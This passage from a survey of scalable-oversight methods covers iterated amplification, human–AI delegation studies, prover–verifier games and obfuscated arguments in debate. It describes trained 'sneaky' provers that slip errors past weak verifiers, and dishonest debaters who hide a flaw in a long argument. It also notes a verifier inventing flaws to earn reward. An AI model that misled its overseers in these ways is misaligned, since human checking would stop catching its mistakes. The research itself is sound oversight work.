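In practice the rounds overlap, and developers train X on a target that changes as X improves. After training, they stop splitting questions into parts and X answers each one directly, perhaps using a quite different method from H's.

The researchers train a second model to predict which sub-questions H would ask and how H would combine the answers. This model then generates most of the training data, so H does not have to take part in every example. The second model has less to learn than X, because splitting a question is easier than answering it.

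Iterated amplification has no outside definition of a good answer. In the transport example, H decides how much inconvenience a cheaper design is worth, and does so only when combining the parts. Christiano and his co-authors hope that X will learn to make such value judgements while it learns the rest of the task.

### A tree of people

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) gives a compact definition. Write Amp(*M*) for the procedure in which a person answers a question with access to a model *M*. Training then repeatedly makes *M* imitate Amp(*M*). If it ever succeeded perfectly, it would reach a model *M*\* that satisfies

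$$M^* = \mathrm{Amp}(M^*).$$

Such a model would answer as a person would if they could consult *M*\*. Each consultation would give the answer of another person who could consult *M*\*, and so on without end. The idealised limit is therefore an enormous tree of people, each of whom thinks briefly about one question and can pass parts of it to the people below. Christiano calls it HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

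The quantified formulas from the theory of debate show why this tree reaches PSPACE. Suppose the person at the top must decide whether ∃*x*∀*y*… φ is true. They ask one assistant about the formula with *x* set to 0 and another about the formula with *x* set to 1, and answer "true" if either assistant does. For a "for all" variable, both assistants must answer "true". With 20 variables, just over a million people at the bottom each check φ for one assignment. Debate needs only one path through this tree, but in amplification nobody chooses a path, so every branch has to return an answer. As with debate, the argument still works when human judgement is an oracle.

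*Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a 2020 forum post, proves the link differently. In its proof, each person carries out one step of a computation, writes down the resulting memory contents and hands them to the next person. If the computation needs only polynomial memory, each person has little to read, although the chain may be exponentially long. The post gives this as a lower bound, which a follow-up raised to EXP. If people may also pass on references to texts too long to read in full, the chain can answer any question that some program is guaranteed to answer.

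Ought, a non-profit that studied how far people can break thinking into small pieces, describes a similar device for assistants in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. A person would keep a reference to an assistant at each stage of a conversation and could later resume from any stage. This is easy with a model because a computer can restore its earlier state, which is impossible with a human assistant.

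These results assume that the model imitates perfectly. A commenter on the complexity post objected that, if PSPACE is larger than P, no physical machine can match the limit's behavior on every question, so a safety argument about the limit doesn't cover any model people can build. The reply was that people reasonably put more trust in a learning algorithm with a proof of convergence, even when they can't meet the proof's conditions. That seems a fair reason to prefer one design over another, but even very rare errors matter in the chain of people. If a computation takes a million steps and each person has a one-in-a-million chance of making a mistake, the probability that nobody makes one is about 37%.

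### Where the idea came from

Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) presents DeepMind's Go program as a proof of concept for this loop. AlphaGo Zero learned to suggest moves and to estimate who was winning. It chose each move by running 1,600 steps of tree search guided by those suggestions and estimates, then trained its suggestions to match the chosen move. Better suggestions made the search stronger, and the stronger search provided a better target. Amplification replaces the tree search with a person who delegates to copies of the model. The 2018 paper also calls its method very similar to Expert Iteration, a 2017 technique that works the same way as AlphaGo Zero.

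Christiano described the tree of people in January 2016, nearly two years before AlphaGo Zero, as a way of specifying what a person would conclude after much more thought. Christiano and colleagues expect delegation to help because organisations often do better than any individual member. They argue that copies of a model should be easier to organise than people, since copies have no office politics or conflicting interests and can work one after another if a task doesn't divide into parallel jobs. The arrangement can also be very inefficient, because even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, that is enough to train on.

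Iterated amplification is therefore only partly borrowed from outside machine learning. Complexity theory describes its limit and organisations provide an analogy, but the training procedure resembles those used for programs that play board games.

An important difference between the two loops is that Go has rules for deciding who won, while amplification has no such external check. As a commenter under the 2017 post observed, even a game between two terrible players ends with a winner, and this corrects the program's estimates. Christiano did not want to use tree search in the real world, because a search that maximises some simple goal there would not keep a system aligned. He thought that letting a well-meaning model "think longer" might make it both more capable and more aligned.

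### The experiments of 2018

Without a final score, the loop might have been unstable, because the model could learn to repeat its own mistakes. Christiano and colleagues tested for this on five algorithmic problems, including the signpost problem, finding the shortest route through a network, and working out the value of a variable after a long list of assignments. Problem sizes grew from 8 to 64 during training. A hand-written program split the questions in place of the person. For comparison, the researchers trained other models directly on correct answers.

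Amplification learned all five tasks with at most modestly more training steps than direct training, though it used about twice the computation per question. It needed far less supervision. Direct training used tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification called the splitting program from 6,000 times (for the variable assignments) to 24,000 times (for the shortest routes).

This is good evidence that the loop can be stable. The researchers chose problems with a known method of splitting, so, as they acknowledge, the results are not evidence that people can split realistic questions. They also expected realistic tasks to need many more examples from people.

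Later work moved to ordinary language. In 2021 researchers at OpenAI trained models to summarise whole books by summarising short passages, then summarising the summaries. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, count this as an early success in applying amplification's principles to a realistic task. Book summaries suit the method unusually well because a book is already divided into parts and a summary can still be good if it misses a detail. Ought studied *factored cognition*, which concerns the more general question of whether people can do difficult thinking in small pieces when each contributor sees only a little of the problem.

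### Compounding error

Suppose a person splits a question into five parts, an assistant splits each of these into five, and so on for four levels. The tree has 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 questions at the bottom. Suppose also that each bottom answer is right 99.9% of the time, that errors are independent, and that the final answer is right only if all 625 are. The probability of a right answer at the top is then

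$$0.999^{625} \approx 0.535.$$

Accuracy falls slowly at first and then faster. Answers are right 99.5% of the time one level above the bottom, 97.5% at the next level, 88.2% at the next and 53.5% at the top. A fifth level would lower this to about 4%. These figures hold only if everyone splits questions and combines answers perfectly. The four-level tree has 156 places where someone does this, and if each also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong, the final answer is right only 46% of the time.

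Distillation lets the tree run with less computation but does not make it more accurate. Each round of training runs only one level, with the model replacing all the levels below, but a model that learns from answers that are 88% right will learn the wrong ones too. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this in the signpost problem, where amplified answers at each depth were slightly less accurate than the model's own answers one level down, because each amplified answer relied on several of the model's answers being right.

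The calculation is too pessimistic for many questions, since few conclusions depend on every supporting detail. If one of thirty cost estimates for a transport system is wrong, the better design will usually still rank first. But one false step in a mathematical proof, or one missed vulnerability in a security review, can make the conclusion wrong.

For those cases, the obvious remedy is to have three independent teams attempt every question at every level and pass the majority's answer upwards. One level above the bottom, each team is wrong about 0.5% of the time, so the majority is wrong only about 0.0075% of the time, which is better than the 0.1% error rate at the bottom. Another level up, the majority is wrong less than once in a million. Errors now shrink at each level instead of growing, so a deeper tree is no less accurate. The full tree would have 50,625 questions at the bottom instead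 of 625, but with distillation each round needs only fifteen sub-answers per question instead of five.

All of this again assumes independent errors, which copies of one model don't make. Xu and colleagues took the majority of twenty answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to each question in a varied test, and the majority was still wrong on 31% of the questions. Using different models only partly solves this. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, where 0 would mean no correlation. Between people and a model it was 0.41. If every answer matters and just one error in ten is common to all three teams, those shared errors alone limit the four-level tree to about 94%.

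Another remedy is to build checks into the splitting, so that a better suggestion can replace a wrong one. In the shortest-route experiment, the program compared the model's suggestion for the first step with an alternative, which it got either by asking again or by picking a neighbouring point at random. It tested whether each candidate was really next to the starting point. If only one was, it took that one, and if both were, it asked further questions about distances to choose between them.

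Part of that check was completely reliable because the program could look up which points were connected. For a question about economic policy, most checks would be further questions to the same model. Checks may also miss obfuscated arguments, which are long false arguments whose flaws nobody can find with the computation available. This is a problem for both amplification and debate.

### Which tasks come apart

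The recent experiments on people and models dividing up a task test something close to one round of amplification, without the distillation. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split each question into parts, answer them and rate its confidence in each answer. People recruited online answered the parts where its confidence was below 0.8 and could overrule its answers to the rest. GPT-5-mini then combined the answers into a final one.

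They tested this on the 191 questions, out of a much larger set, on which the model's confidence was lowest. Human accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on reading comprehension, by 18 on a set of expert-level academic questions and by 10 on finding facts by searching. It did not improve on any of three datasets about detecting deception, and it fell by 41.7 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

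The researchers traced the failure on deception to how GPT-5-mini had split the question. Given a conversation in which an AI might be deceiving someone about gardening, the model produced sub-questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. The assistants could therefore have answered every sub-question correctly without bringing anyone closer to the right verdict. More accurate assistants would not have helped, and redundancy would have helped only if some of the teams had split the question differently.

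The large gain on reading comprehension is also less encouraging than it looks, because only 0.5% of the sub-questions on that task went to people and the model handled the rest. The samples were also tiny. The researchers selected about a tenth of each dataset, or some 30 reading comprehension questions and 15 from GPQA Diamond, and then set part of these aside for calibration. The participants were not experts, which matters a great deal for the science questions. The pattern fits the idea that delegation works best when a task contains separate sub-problems, but the individual percentages deserve little weight.

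Shi and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the earlier one, ran a larger study with 3,957 questions and 416 people. They tried to prevent the gardening mistake by having the model state the overall objective and explain why each sub-question mattered to that objective. When they delegated this way using Gemini, the accuracy of three-person committees rose only from 62.5% to 64.5%.

That small average combines two larger changes in opposite directions. On questions that Gemini alone got right, the committees improved by 11.5 points. On questions that Gemini got wrong, their accuracy dropped from 36.2% to 21.8%. When people reviewed detailed plans for unsafe actions by an AI agent, delegation reduced their accuracy from 89.7% to 84.9%. The comparison is observational, so delegation may not be the only cause, but the sessions suggest how it could be a cause. On a test of cultural knowledge,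 the model had already filled in 96% of the sub-answers, and people mostly reviewed them instead of working out answers themselves.

For oversight, the drop matters more than the small average gain. If a person agrees with the model more often, including when it is wrong, their feedback will correct fewer of its mistakes during training. Delegation may let the overseer judge longer and harder tasks while making the overseer less reliable at catching the model's own mistakes.

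Neither study refutes iterated amplification. In the 2018 design, the person chooses the sub-questions and combines the answers, whereas in these studies the model did both and people filled gaps. But a developer who wanted to save human time would be tempted to use a similar setup to the studies.

### What still depends on the person

As the model improves, the person receives better answers, so the same few minutes of human work can settle a harder question. In the signpost problem, the journeys that X could handle grew from 3 steps to 63, although the rule for halving a journey never changed. This part of the method gets stronger with the model and needs no new human insight in each round.

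Iterated amplification needs someone who can split the question usefully and see how the parts fit together. In *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) consider this hard to scale to complex tasks and propose training a model to do the splitting. A second model, at about human level and regularly retrained on people's feedback, would solve and judge each part. The splitting model would earn reward for parts that pass and for a complete solution that an automatic check finds correct.

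This removes the human bottleneck but adds the assumption that a whole made from acceptable parts will be acceptable. Mai and his co-authors show how this could fail. An AI agent has to book a restaurant that suits a group of friends, using three harmless sub-tasks: ask a person for their preferences, find a restaurant that everyone likes, and book a table. If the agent books a table at every restaurant that anyone mentions and then looks for one they all like, it has carried out each sub-task properly but left the other restaurants holding tables that no one will use. They suggest restricting how a model may combine parts, or having the human-level model judge a summary of the whole plan. They have not yet tested how often acceptable parts produce an acceptable whole.

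Christiano and colleagues also expected people to let the model choose the sub-questions once it was sophisticated enough. The choice of sub-questions could then improve with the model, but errors in it would be harder to notice because the person would see only the parts the model had selected. In debate, an opponent is rewarded for pointing out what a debater has omitted. Basic amplification gives no copy of the model that job, so it is up to the person to ask what the sub-questions leave out.

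## Prover–verifier games: solutions that a weaker model can check

In a prover–verifier game, the weak verifier must find mistakes itself, and it learns to do this by training on misleading solutions. The game has no second debater, so it is closer than debate to the interactive proofs of complexity theory.

### From interactive proofs to a learning game

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985, and Babai published a similar idea the same year. In a simple example, a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and a woman claims that one is red and the other green. He hides the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. She can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but otherwise she can only guess, and her chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is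 about one in a million.

This test has the two properties that define an interactive proof. It is *complete*, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim. It is also *sound*, meaning that even an arbitrarily powerful prover has at most a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false claim.

A person invented the test with the balls. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, asked whether two neural networks could learn such a test by playing a game. For each yes-or-no question, the prover sends the verifier one message, and the verifier gives a probability *p* that the answer is yes. The verifier's loss is −log *p* if the answer is yes and −log(1 − *p*) if it is no, so its loss is lower when it gives the correct answer a higher probability. The prover's loss is always −log *p*, so it falls as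 *p* rises, even when the correct answer is no.

The two networks share a goal when the correct answer is yes, so the prover learns to supply evidence. If the answer is no, the prover is an adversary, and the verifier learns which messages to reject. With only one message, the game is closer to a written NP proof than to a full interactive proof.

In one test, each image was a 10 × 10 grid of red and blue squares containing a plus sign, and the verifier had to decide which colour the plus sign was. It could examine only part of the image, so it depended on the prover to tell it where to look. The prover learned to send the position of the plus sign when its claim was true. When the claim was false, it sent the position of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier learned to reject it.

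### Why the verifier has to move first

A player moves in this game by choosing a whole strategy, which for a neural network means its weights. Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the game, which differ in who chooses first and when the players see the question. A complete and sound proof system is an equilibrium in only three of them.

If the verifier sees the question before choosing its strategy, it can choose "always say yes" when the answer is yes and "always say no" when it is no. This lets it avoid all mistakes without learning to check anything.

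If the prover chooses first, it does best by sending messages that carry no information. Suppose half the answers are yes. Without information from the messages, the verifier can do no better than *p* = 0.5, which gives the prover a loss of 0.69 per question (using natural logarithms). If the messages instead made the verifier 99% sure of the right answer every time, the prover's loss would be 0.01 when the answer was yes and 4.61 when it was no, an average of 2.31. The researchers call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the tactic of spreading so much disinformation that people can no longer tell what is true.

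If the prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time, a good proof system is an equilibrium, but bad equilibria also exist. For example, if the verifier ignores the prover, the prover has no reason to send anything useful, and neither gains by changing strategy alone.

These failures disappear if the verifier commits to a rule before seeing the question and the prover then responds. For example, if the verifier accepts only when it finds a red plus sign at the position the prover names, the prover's best response is to name the right position. An equilibrium in which one player leads and the other responds as well as possible is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*. Anil and colleagues proved that when the verifier leads, every such equilibrium is a complete and sound proof system. The proof assumes that some strategy available to the verifier is good enough for the task.

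Computing the prover's best response at every training step takes a lot of computation, so the researchers updated the two networks in turn, as if they were choosing simultaneously. They then tested the verifier by freezing it and either training the prover further or searching directly for messages that would fool it. On the plus-sign task, where a score of 1 means that the verifier was never fooled, the verifier scored 1.0 against the prover and 0.99 against the direct search. A verifier trained only with a cooperative prover scored 0 in both tests.

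### School mathematics and the cost of legibility

In 2024, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They started from a problem with ordinary reinforcement learning. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems, its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

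In their version of the game, the prover writes a full solution and the verifier scores how convincing it is. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, but in the main experiment the verifier had used about a thousandth of the prover's computation in pretraining. A single prover model played two roles, depending on its instructions:

| Role | Correct solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Gains more the higher the verifier scores it | Loses more the higher the verifier scores it |
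| Sneaky | Loses more the higher the verifier scores it | Gains more the higher the verifier scores it |

These payoffs apply to solutions that the verifier scores above average. All others receive the same penalty.

In each round of training, the researchers first trained the verifier on correct and incorrect solutions, including some from earlier rounds, and then trained the prover against it. A trick that fooled the verifier in one round became part of its training data for the next.

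In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, a sneaky solution correctly gave Shawna's age as 9 but then gave 5 × 9 as 36. By the third round, the arithmetic was right, but the solution gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and therefore her father's as 75. The second mistake is harder to spot because the reader has to compare the solution with the question.

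The verifier became harder to fool over successive rounds. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by training new sneaky provers against verifiers from different rounds. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining computation, none of the new provers succeeded within 8,000 training steps against any verifier after the initial round. When it had a thousandth, some still succeeded until the fourth round.

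The helpful prover's accuracy also rose, but less than with ordinary training. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give its accuracy as 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. OpenAI describes the gain as half that from ordinary training, which would put the starting model at around 40%. The gap in accuracy between the two trained models is known as the *legibility tax*.

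To test whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check, the researchers gave 75 contractors up to 45 seconds to judge each solution. They collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four people who did no better than chance. Over the rounds of the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they were about as accurate as they had been on the starting model's solutions, although the prover now solved many more problems. The game therefore avoided the loss of legibility caused by ordinary training, but did not clearly make solutions more legible than the starting model's.

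The evidence about sneaky solutions is weaker. People judged them less accurately in later rounds, which suggests tricks that fool a small verifier also fool people. But this result comes from a pilot study with ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that practice or fatigue affected it.

The choice of payoffs made a large difference. The researchers' theorem about equilibria, which is similar to Anil's, requires that a prover always earn more for a solution that fits its role than for one that does not. The main experiment broke this condition by penalising every unconvincing solution, yet alternative payoffs that followed the theory more closely worked worse. The researchers suspect that under the alternative payoffs the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style instead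 of checking the mathematics. A very small model's results support this explanation. It could easily tell the two provers apart throughout training with the alternative payoffs, but could do little better than guess by the last round of the main experiment. The researchers tuned the alternative less carefully, so the comparison is only suggestive.

During training, the method also relied on a program that compared each final answer with the known correct one, which would be impossible for the hard questions where people most need help. All the problems came from one easy dataset.

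### A translator for the solver's answers

The accuracy loss may arise because one model has to find the answer and explain it in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues suggested training a second model to turn the first model's reasoning into a readable proof. They noted that this would also avoid direct training pressure on the first model's reasoning, since such pressure might teach the model to hide its intentions.

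In their version of this, Kim and Lee first train a *solver* only for correctness and then leave it unchanged. A *translator* rewrites the solver's solution for the verifier. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's final answer and make the solution convincing. In its sneaky role, it receives the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. As before, the verifier learns to separate solutions with right answers from those with wrong ones.

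They proved that in the verifier-led version of this game, the equilibria are exactly those in which the translator keeps every answer and the verifier accepts all the translator's correct solutions and rejects every wrong one. If the solver is wrong, a faithful translator has to argue for the same wrong answer, and a sound verifier rejects the argument. The solver therefore no longer has to be right about everything for its solutions to be made legible.

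The experiment used Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and translator and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier. The solver answered 57.0% of the 1,024 test problems correctly. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time and so scored 56.9%. A prover that Kim and Lee trained with a method similar to Kirchner's scored 22.3%.

That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. The original game reduced accuracy by about 20 points, while Kim and Lee's reproduction reduced it by almost 35. They acknowledge that their ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which could be another main cause of the loss. The translated solutions generally became shorter and better organised over the rounds, but Kim and Lee did no tests with people, so it is unknown whether people can judge these solutions more accurately.

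A readable translation also might not describe how the solver reached its answer. This doesn't matter for checking mathematics, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found. It would matter to someone who wanted to know why a model had recommended a particular medical treatment.

### Checking the critic

Proofs, unlike school math problems, have no final number that a program can compare with the right one, so rewarding a model for good proofs requires someone or something to read them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), by Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training a language model as a verifier that looks for problems in proofs. The model that writes the proofs is rewarded for their quality and for finding and correcting its own mistakes.

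A verifier can also report problems that don't exist. If training rewarded it only for giving bad proofs low marks, it could invent a flaw in a bad proof and still earn the reward. DeepSeek therefore added *meta-verification*, a check on whether the reported problems are real, which greatly reduced the number of invented ones. The researchers alternated between improving the verifier and using it to improve the proof writer. As proofs became harder to check, they used more computation for verification and used the results as new training labels, without people marking the proofs.

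This is an example of scaling with compute in large-scale training, and it partly removes the need for known answers, which limited Kirchner's experiment. But it leaves out the sneaky prover, and it was meant to produce better mathematics, not to let a much weaker party supervise a model. The same model can write and verify proofs, so progress on one task can help with the other, but some of its blind spots may affect both.

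Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, call this a "debate-like training protocol" because one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. The resemblance alone does not show that DeepSeek borrowed the idea, since engineers trying to reward good proofs could well have arrived at the same structure without complexity theory. The conclusion of *DeepSeekMath-V2* presents the method as a way to go beyond rewards for correct final answers and mentions neither debate nor interactive proofs.

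*Self-proving models*, by contrast, explicitly use interactive proofs. Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum designed them in 2024 to give an answer and then prove to a verifier that it is correct. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) notes that this work concerns computations for which interactive proofs already exist. The verifier is a fixed algorithm, and only the prover learns.

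This gives self-proving models an advantage over games in which both sides learn. If training goes badly, the prover may fail to convince the verifier of a correct answer, but its chance of passing off a wrong one remains small, because the verifier is sound against every prover. *Neural interactive proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2025) are another attempt to check a model's output using a single prover. Kirchner and colleagues expected that letting the verifier ask several rounds of questions would greatly reduce the training data needed.

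### When one prover is enough for a human judge

A fixed verifier is available only for questions that people can define mathematically. When the answer depends on human judgement, the theory treats the person as an oracle, and the standard single-prover results no longer apply because they do not relativise. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) looked for single-prover methods that would still work with such an oracle.

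Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no interactive proof system works for all computations that consult an oracle. Chen, Kalai and Xi explain why with a computation that queries the oracle many times and whose result depends on every answer. Suppose a contract has 10,000 clauses and is acceptable only if an expert would approve all of them. The expert would reject just one, but the prover claims the expert would approve it. A verifier who asks the expert about 100 clauses chosen at random has a 1% chance of finding the bad one. In a debate, the opponent could point to that clause, and the expert would need to read only that one.

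A single prover can be enough if no small group of answers decides the result. Chen and her co-authors call a computation *ε-robust* if changing at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes its result. Suppose a company wants to know whether people would find most of a chatbot's 10,000 replies helpful, and the true figure is 40%. To claim a majority, the prover has to misreport at least a tenth of the answers. If the verifier asks people about 50 random replies, the probability of missing every lie is

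$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.005.$$

The same 50 checks would be enough for ten million replies. But if the true figure were 49.9%, the prover could change the result with very few lies, and 50 checks would probably miss them.

Spot checks only work if the prover can't change its answers after hearing which ones the verifier will check. The most efficient of the protocols for robust computations prevents this with cryptography:

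1. The prover lists every question that the computation asks the oracle, together with the answers, and sends the verifier a short digital fingerprint of the list. It can later reveal any entry but cannot change one without detection.
2. The prover gives a short proof that the computation reaches the claimed result if the listed answers are right.
3. The verifier picks random entries, their number proportional to 1/ε, and the prover reveals them.
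4. The verifier puts those questions to the oracle and rejects the claim if any answer differs.

This protocol is secure only against provers with realistic limits on their computation. Another version is secure against any prover, but it takes many more rounds of messages, and it needs more questions to the oracle when some questions depend on earlier answers. A different protocol needs only one question and no robustness, but the oracle's answers must fit a low-degree polynomial. That is possible for a database, but nobody has such a polynomial for human judgement.

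Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement when people make mistakes, since a conclusion is not worth much if one wrong answer could overturn it. They suggest that many tasks could become robust through redundancy, for instance by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against accidental errors but does not solve the contract problem. With five people per clause there are 50,000 answers, and the prover has to change only three of them to hide the bad clause. Asking more people doesn't help, because the prover still needs to change only slightly more than one answer in 20,000. Some questions depend on a single detail, probably including many questions about safety.

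The protocol also gives the prover access to the oracle. If the oracle is a person, the prover would in practice have to predict most of the person's answers. A prover that honestly predicted 99% of them correctly would pass all 50 checks only about 60% of the time. A practical version would have to tolerate some disagreement, so it would need more checks to distinguish honest mistakes from lies.

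Li and colleagues note that the whole computation must also be fixed at the start. They show that robustness is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity, which measures how easily errors in a few supporting claims overturn a conclusion. Debate protocols based on this measure let the debaters break a question down as they go. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* continues the search for single-prover methods, again for robust computations.

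### What the verifier has to be able to do

As the prover improves, it can give the same verifier checkable solutions to harder problems. A proof that nobody could find last year may take no longer to read than an easy one. In Chen, Kalai and Xi's main protocol, the number of questions people must answer depends on the computation's robustness rather than its size. Prover–verifier games can therefore help people check solutions to harder problems without a matching increase in human work.

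The reliability of these games depends on the verifier being capable enough, and the theorems about their equilibria assume that it is. Anil and colleagues assume that at least one of the verifier's possible strategies is good enough for the task. Kim and Lee's proof assumes that a perfect classifier exists, and the proof by Kirchner and colleagues assumes that the verifier makes no mistakes at equilibrium. These results show that the payoffs lead towards honest, checkable solutions if a weak verifier can do the checking. They do not establish whether it can, which will vary by subject.

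Kirchner's experiments give some idea of how much weaker than the prover the verifier can be. Training behaved similarly with verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size. With a verifier a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and produced poor solutions. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a model like itself. The researchers could not rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems.

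If the limit at the lower end is real, a verifier that works today could stop working after the prover's computation has grown tenfold. Developers can train a larger verifier, but the small verifier in these experiments stood in for a person, and people's ability to check solutions doesn't grow with the prover. A larger verifier may accept solutions that people can no longer follow.

Kirchner and colleagues' definition of soundness also covers only sneaky provers of the same kind as the helpful one. It excludes more capable provers, so developers would have to repeat the training and tests for each new generation of models. They would also need new evidence that people can still judge the solutions. So far, that evidence consists of people judging solutions to school mathematics problems in 45 seconds each.

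## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find, and the protocols that answer them

The judge has less to do in debate than in a prover–verifier game because a second debater looks for the mistakes, but the method then depends on that debater finding them. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, described the hope that the judge can learn something about a model's whole tree of claims and supporting claims when the debaters follow one path down it to something a person can check. This works only if a debater can choose the right branch at each step. Barnes's experiments with human debaters showed that sometimes neither can.

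### Physics debates between people

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe experiments from the second half of 2019 in which people played the parts of the models. One debater honestly defended the right answer to a question, another defended a clearly worse one, and a judge with less expertise tried to tell which answer was right. If laypeople could not get honest answers from human experts this way, they were unlikely to get them from a model that knew more physics than any person.

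The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the transcript. They set the target this high because a small improvement over an unaided judge would not have shown that honesty had a systematic advantage.

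Whenever a dishonest tactic worked, the team changed the rules to stop it. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them, so the new rules made each round focus on one disputed claim from the round before. They then exploited ambiguity. In a problem about an iceberg containing air, "the iceberg's displacement" could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and the air, and a debater could switch meanings depending on which step was under attack. The team introduced cross-examination to prevent this.

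They had no remedy for the next tactic. Barnes was playing both sides in a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water further. She believed that without friction both had to squirt equally far, since otherwise a perpetual motion machine would be possible. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which says that a fluid at constant height has lower pressure where it flows faster. The principle seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure and would therefore squirt water further. She was fairly sure this was wrong, but she couldn't find the faulty step, even though she had made the argument herself.

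A judge might have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing. Barnes and her co-authors did not want to rely on that, because debate is supposed to spare the judge from weighing two large arguments against each other. Weighing them is harder the less the judge knows about the subject.

### A recipe for hiding a mistake

In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano called this an *obfuscated argument* and gave a general method for making one. The dishonest debater picks a related claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. They then argue that the claim is true and that it supports their answer, and they defend each of those statements by repeating the method. Eventually they are either defending something true or have collected many false claims that they can treat as established.

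An example in formal logic shows how a dishonest debater can hide an error. Suppose a conclusion F is false, and A is a statement that neither debater can settle. The dishonest debater claims that A is true and that A implies F. "A implies F" is false only when A is true and F is false, so the second claim is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is false. Exactly one of them is false, and nobody knows which. The debater can split each claim again using a new unsettled statement and still have only one false claim, which after twenty rounds of splitting is one of more than a million.

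Judges can't reliably recognise such arguments by their length, or by the fact that every step has to hold, because Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments often look the same. Two honest arguments about physics each had around 30 claims when the debaters had worked out less than half of the argument. The remaining disagreements were very small, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. A dishonest debater can also claim that a sound argument must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge then has the same evidence whether the argument is sound or flawed: a long argument, one debater who trusts it, and another who doubts it but can't point to an error.

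The researchers could make such an argument for every physics problem they were studying, which shows that the tactic is easy to use. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so the experiments don't show how often it would succeed against a determined specialist.

### Why the problem can grow with the models

The 2018 theorem avoids obfuscated arguments by assuming debaters with unlimited computation, who can find any flaw. In its example about counting primes, Bob wins by choosing the half of the range where Alice's count is wrong. Barnes and colleagues considered what happens when the range is too long to count and both debaters can only estimate. Suppose Alice adds 1,000 to the true count and divides the excess evenly between the halves. Each half is then about 500 too high, so Bob has no reason to prefer either. After ten halvings the excess is about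 one, and at each further halving Bob has an even chance of choosing the half without the error. If it takes thirty more halvings to reach a range that the debaters can count exactly, the chance that Bob's range still contains the error is about one in a billion.

Alice's work grows much more slowly than Bob's as the problem gets larger. RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge, is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that it has factors without finding them. If Alice claims that it has none, she can split the possible factors into a lower and an upper range and say that neither contains one. Bob picks a range, and she splits that one in the same way. She needs about a thousand short statements to reach a single candidate. To be sure of choosing correctly, Bob would have to factor the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer.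 Doubling the number's length would roughly double the statements Alice needs but make Bob's task enormously harder.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that a proof that the quick test works is much easier to check than a search for factors. The physics arguments had no similar feature that the honest debater could point out.

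A stronger honest debater will find flaws that a weaker one would miss, but a stronger dishonest debater can construct longer arguments on harder subjects. The dishonest debater needs only an argument whose flaw neither side can find, so training two equally strong models doesn't ensure that debate stays reliable as they improve. If the debaters can only do polynomial-time computation, the set of questions that debate can settle shrinks from PSPACE to MA, which is like NP except that the verifier can also toss coins when checking a proof.

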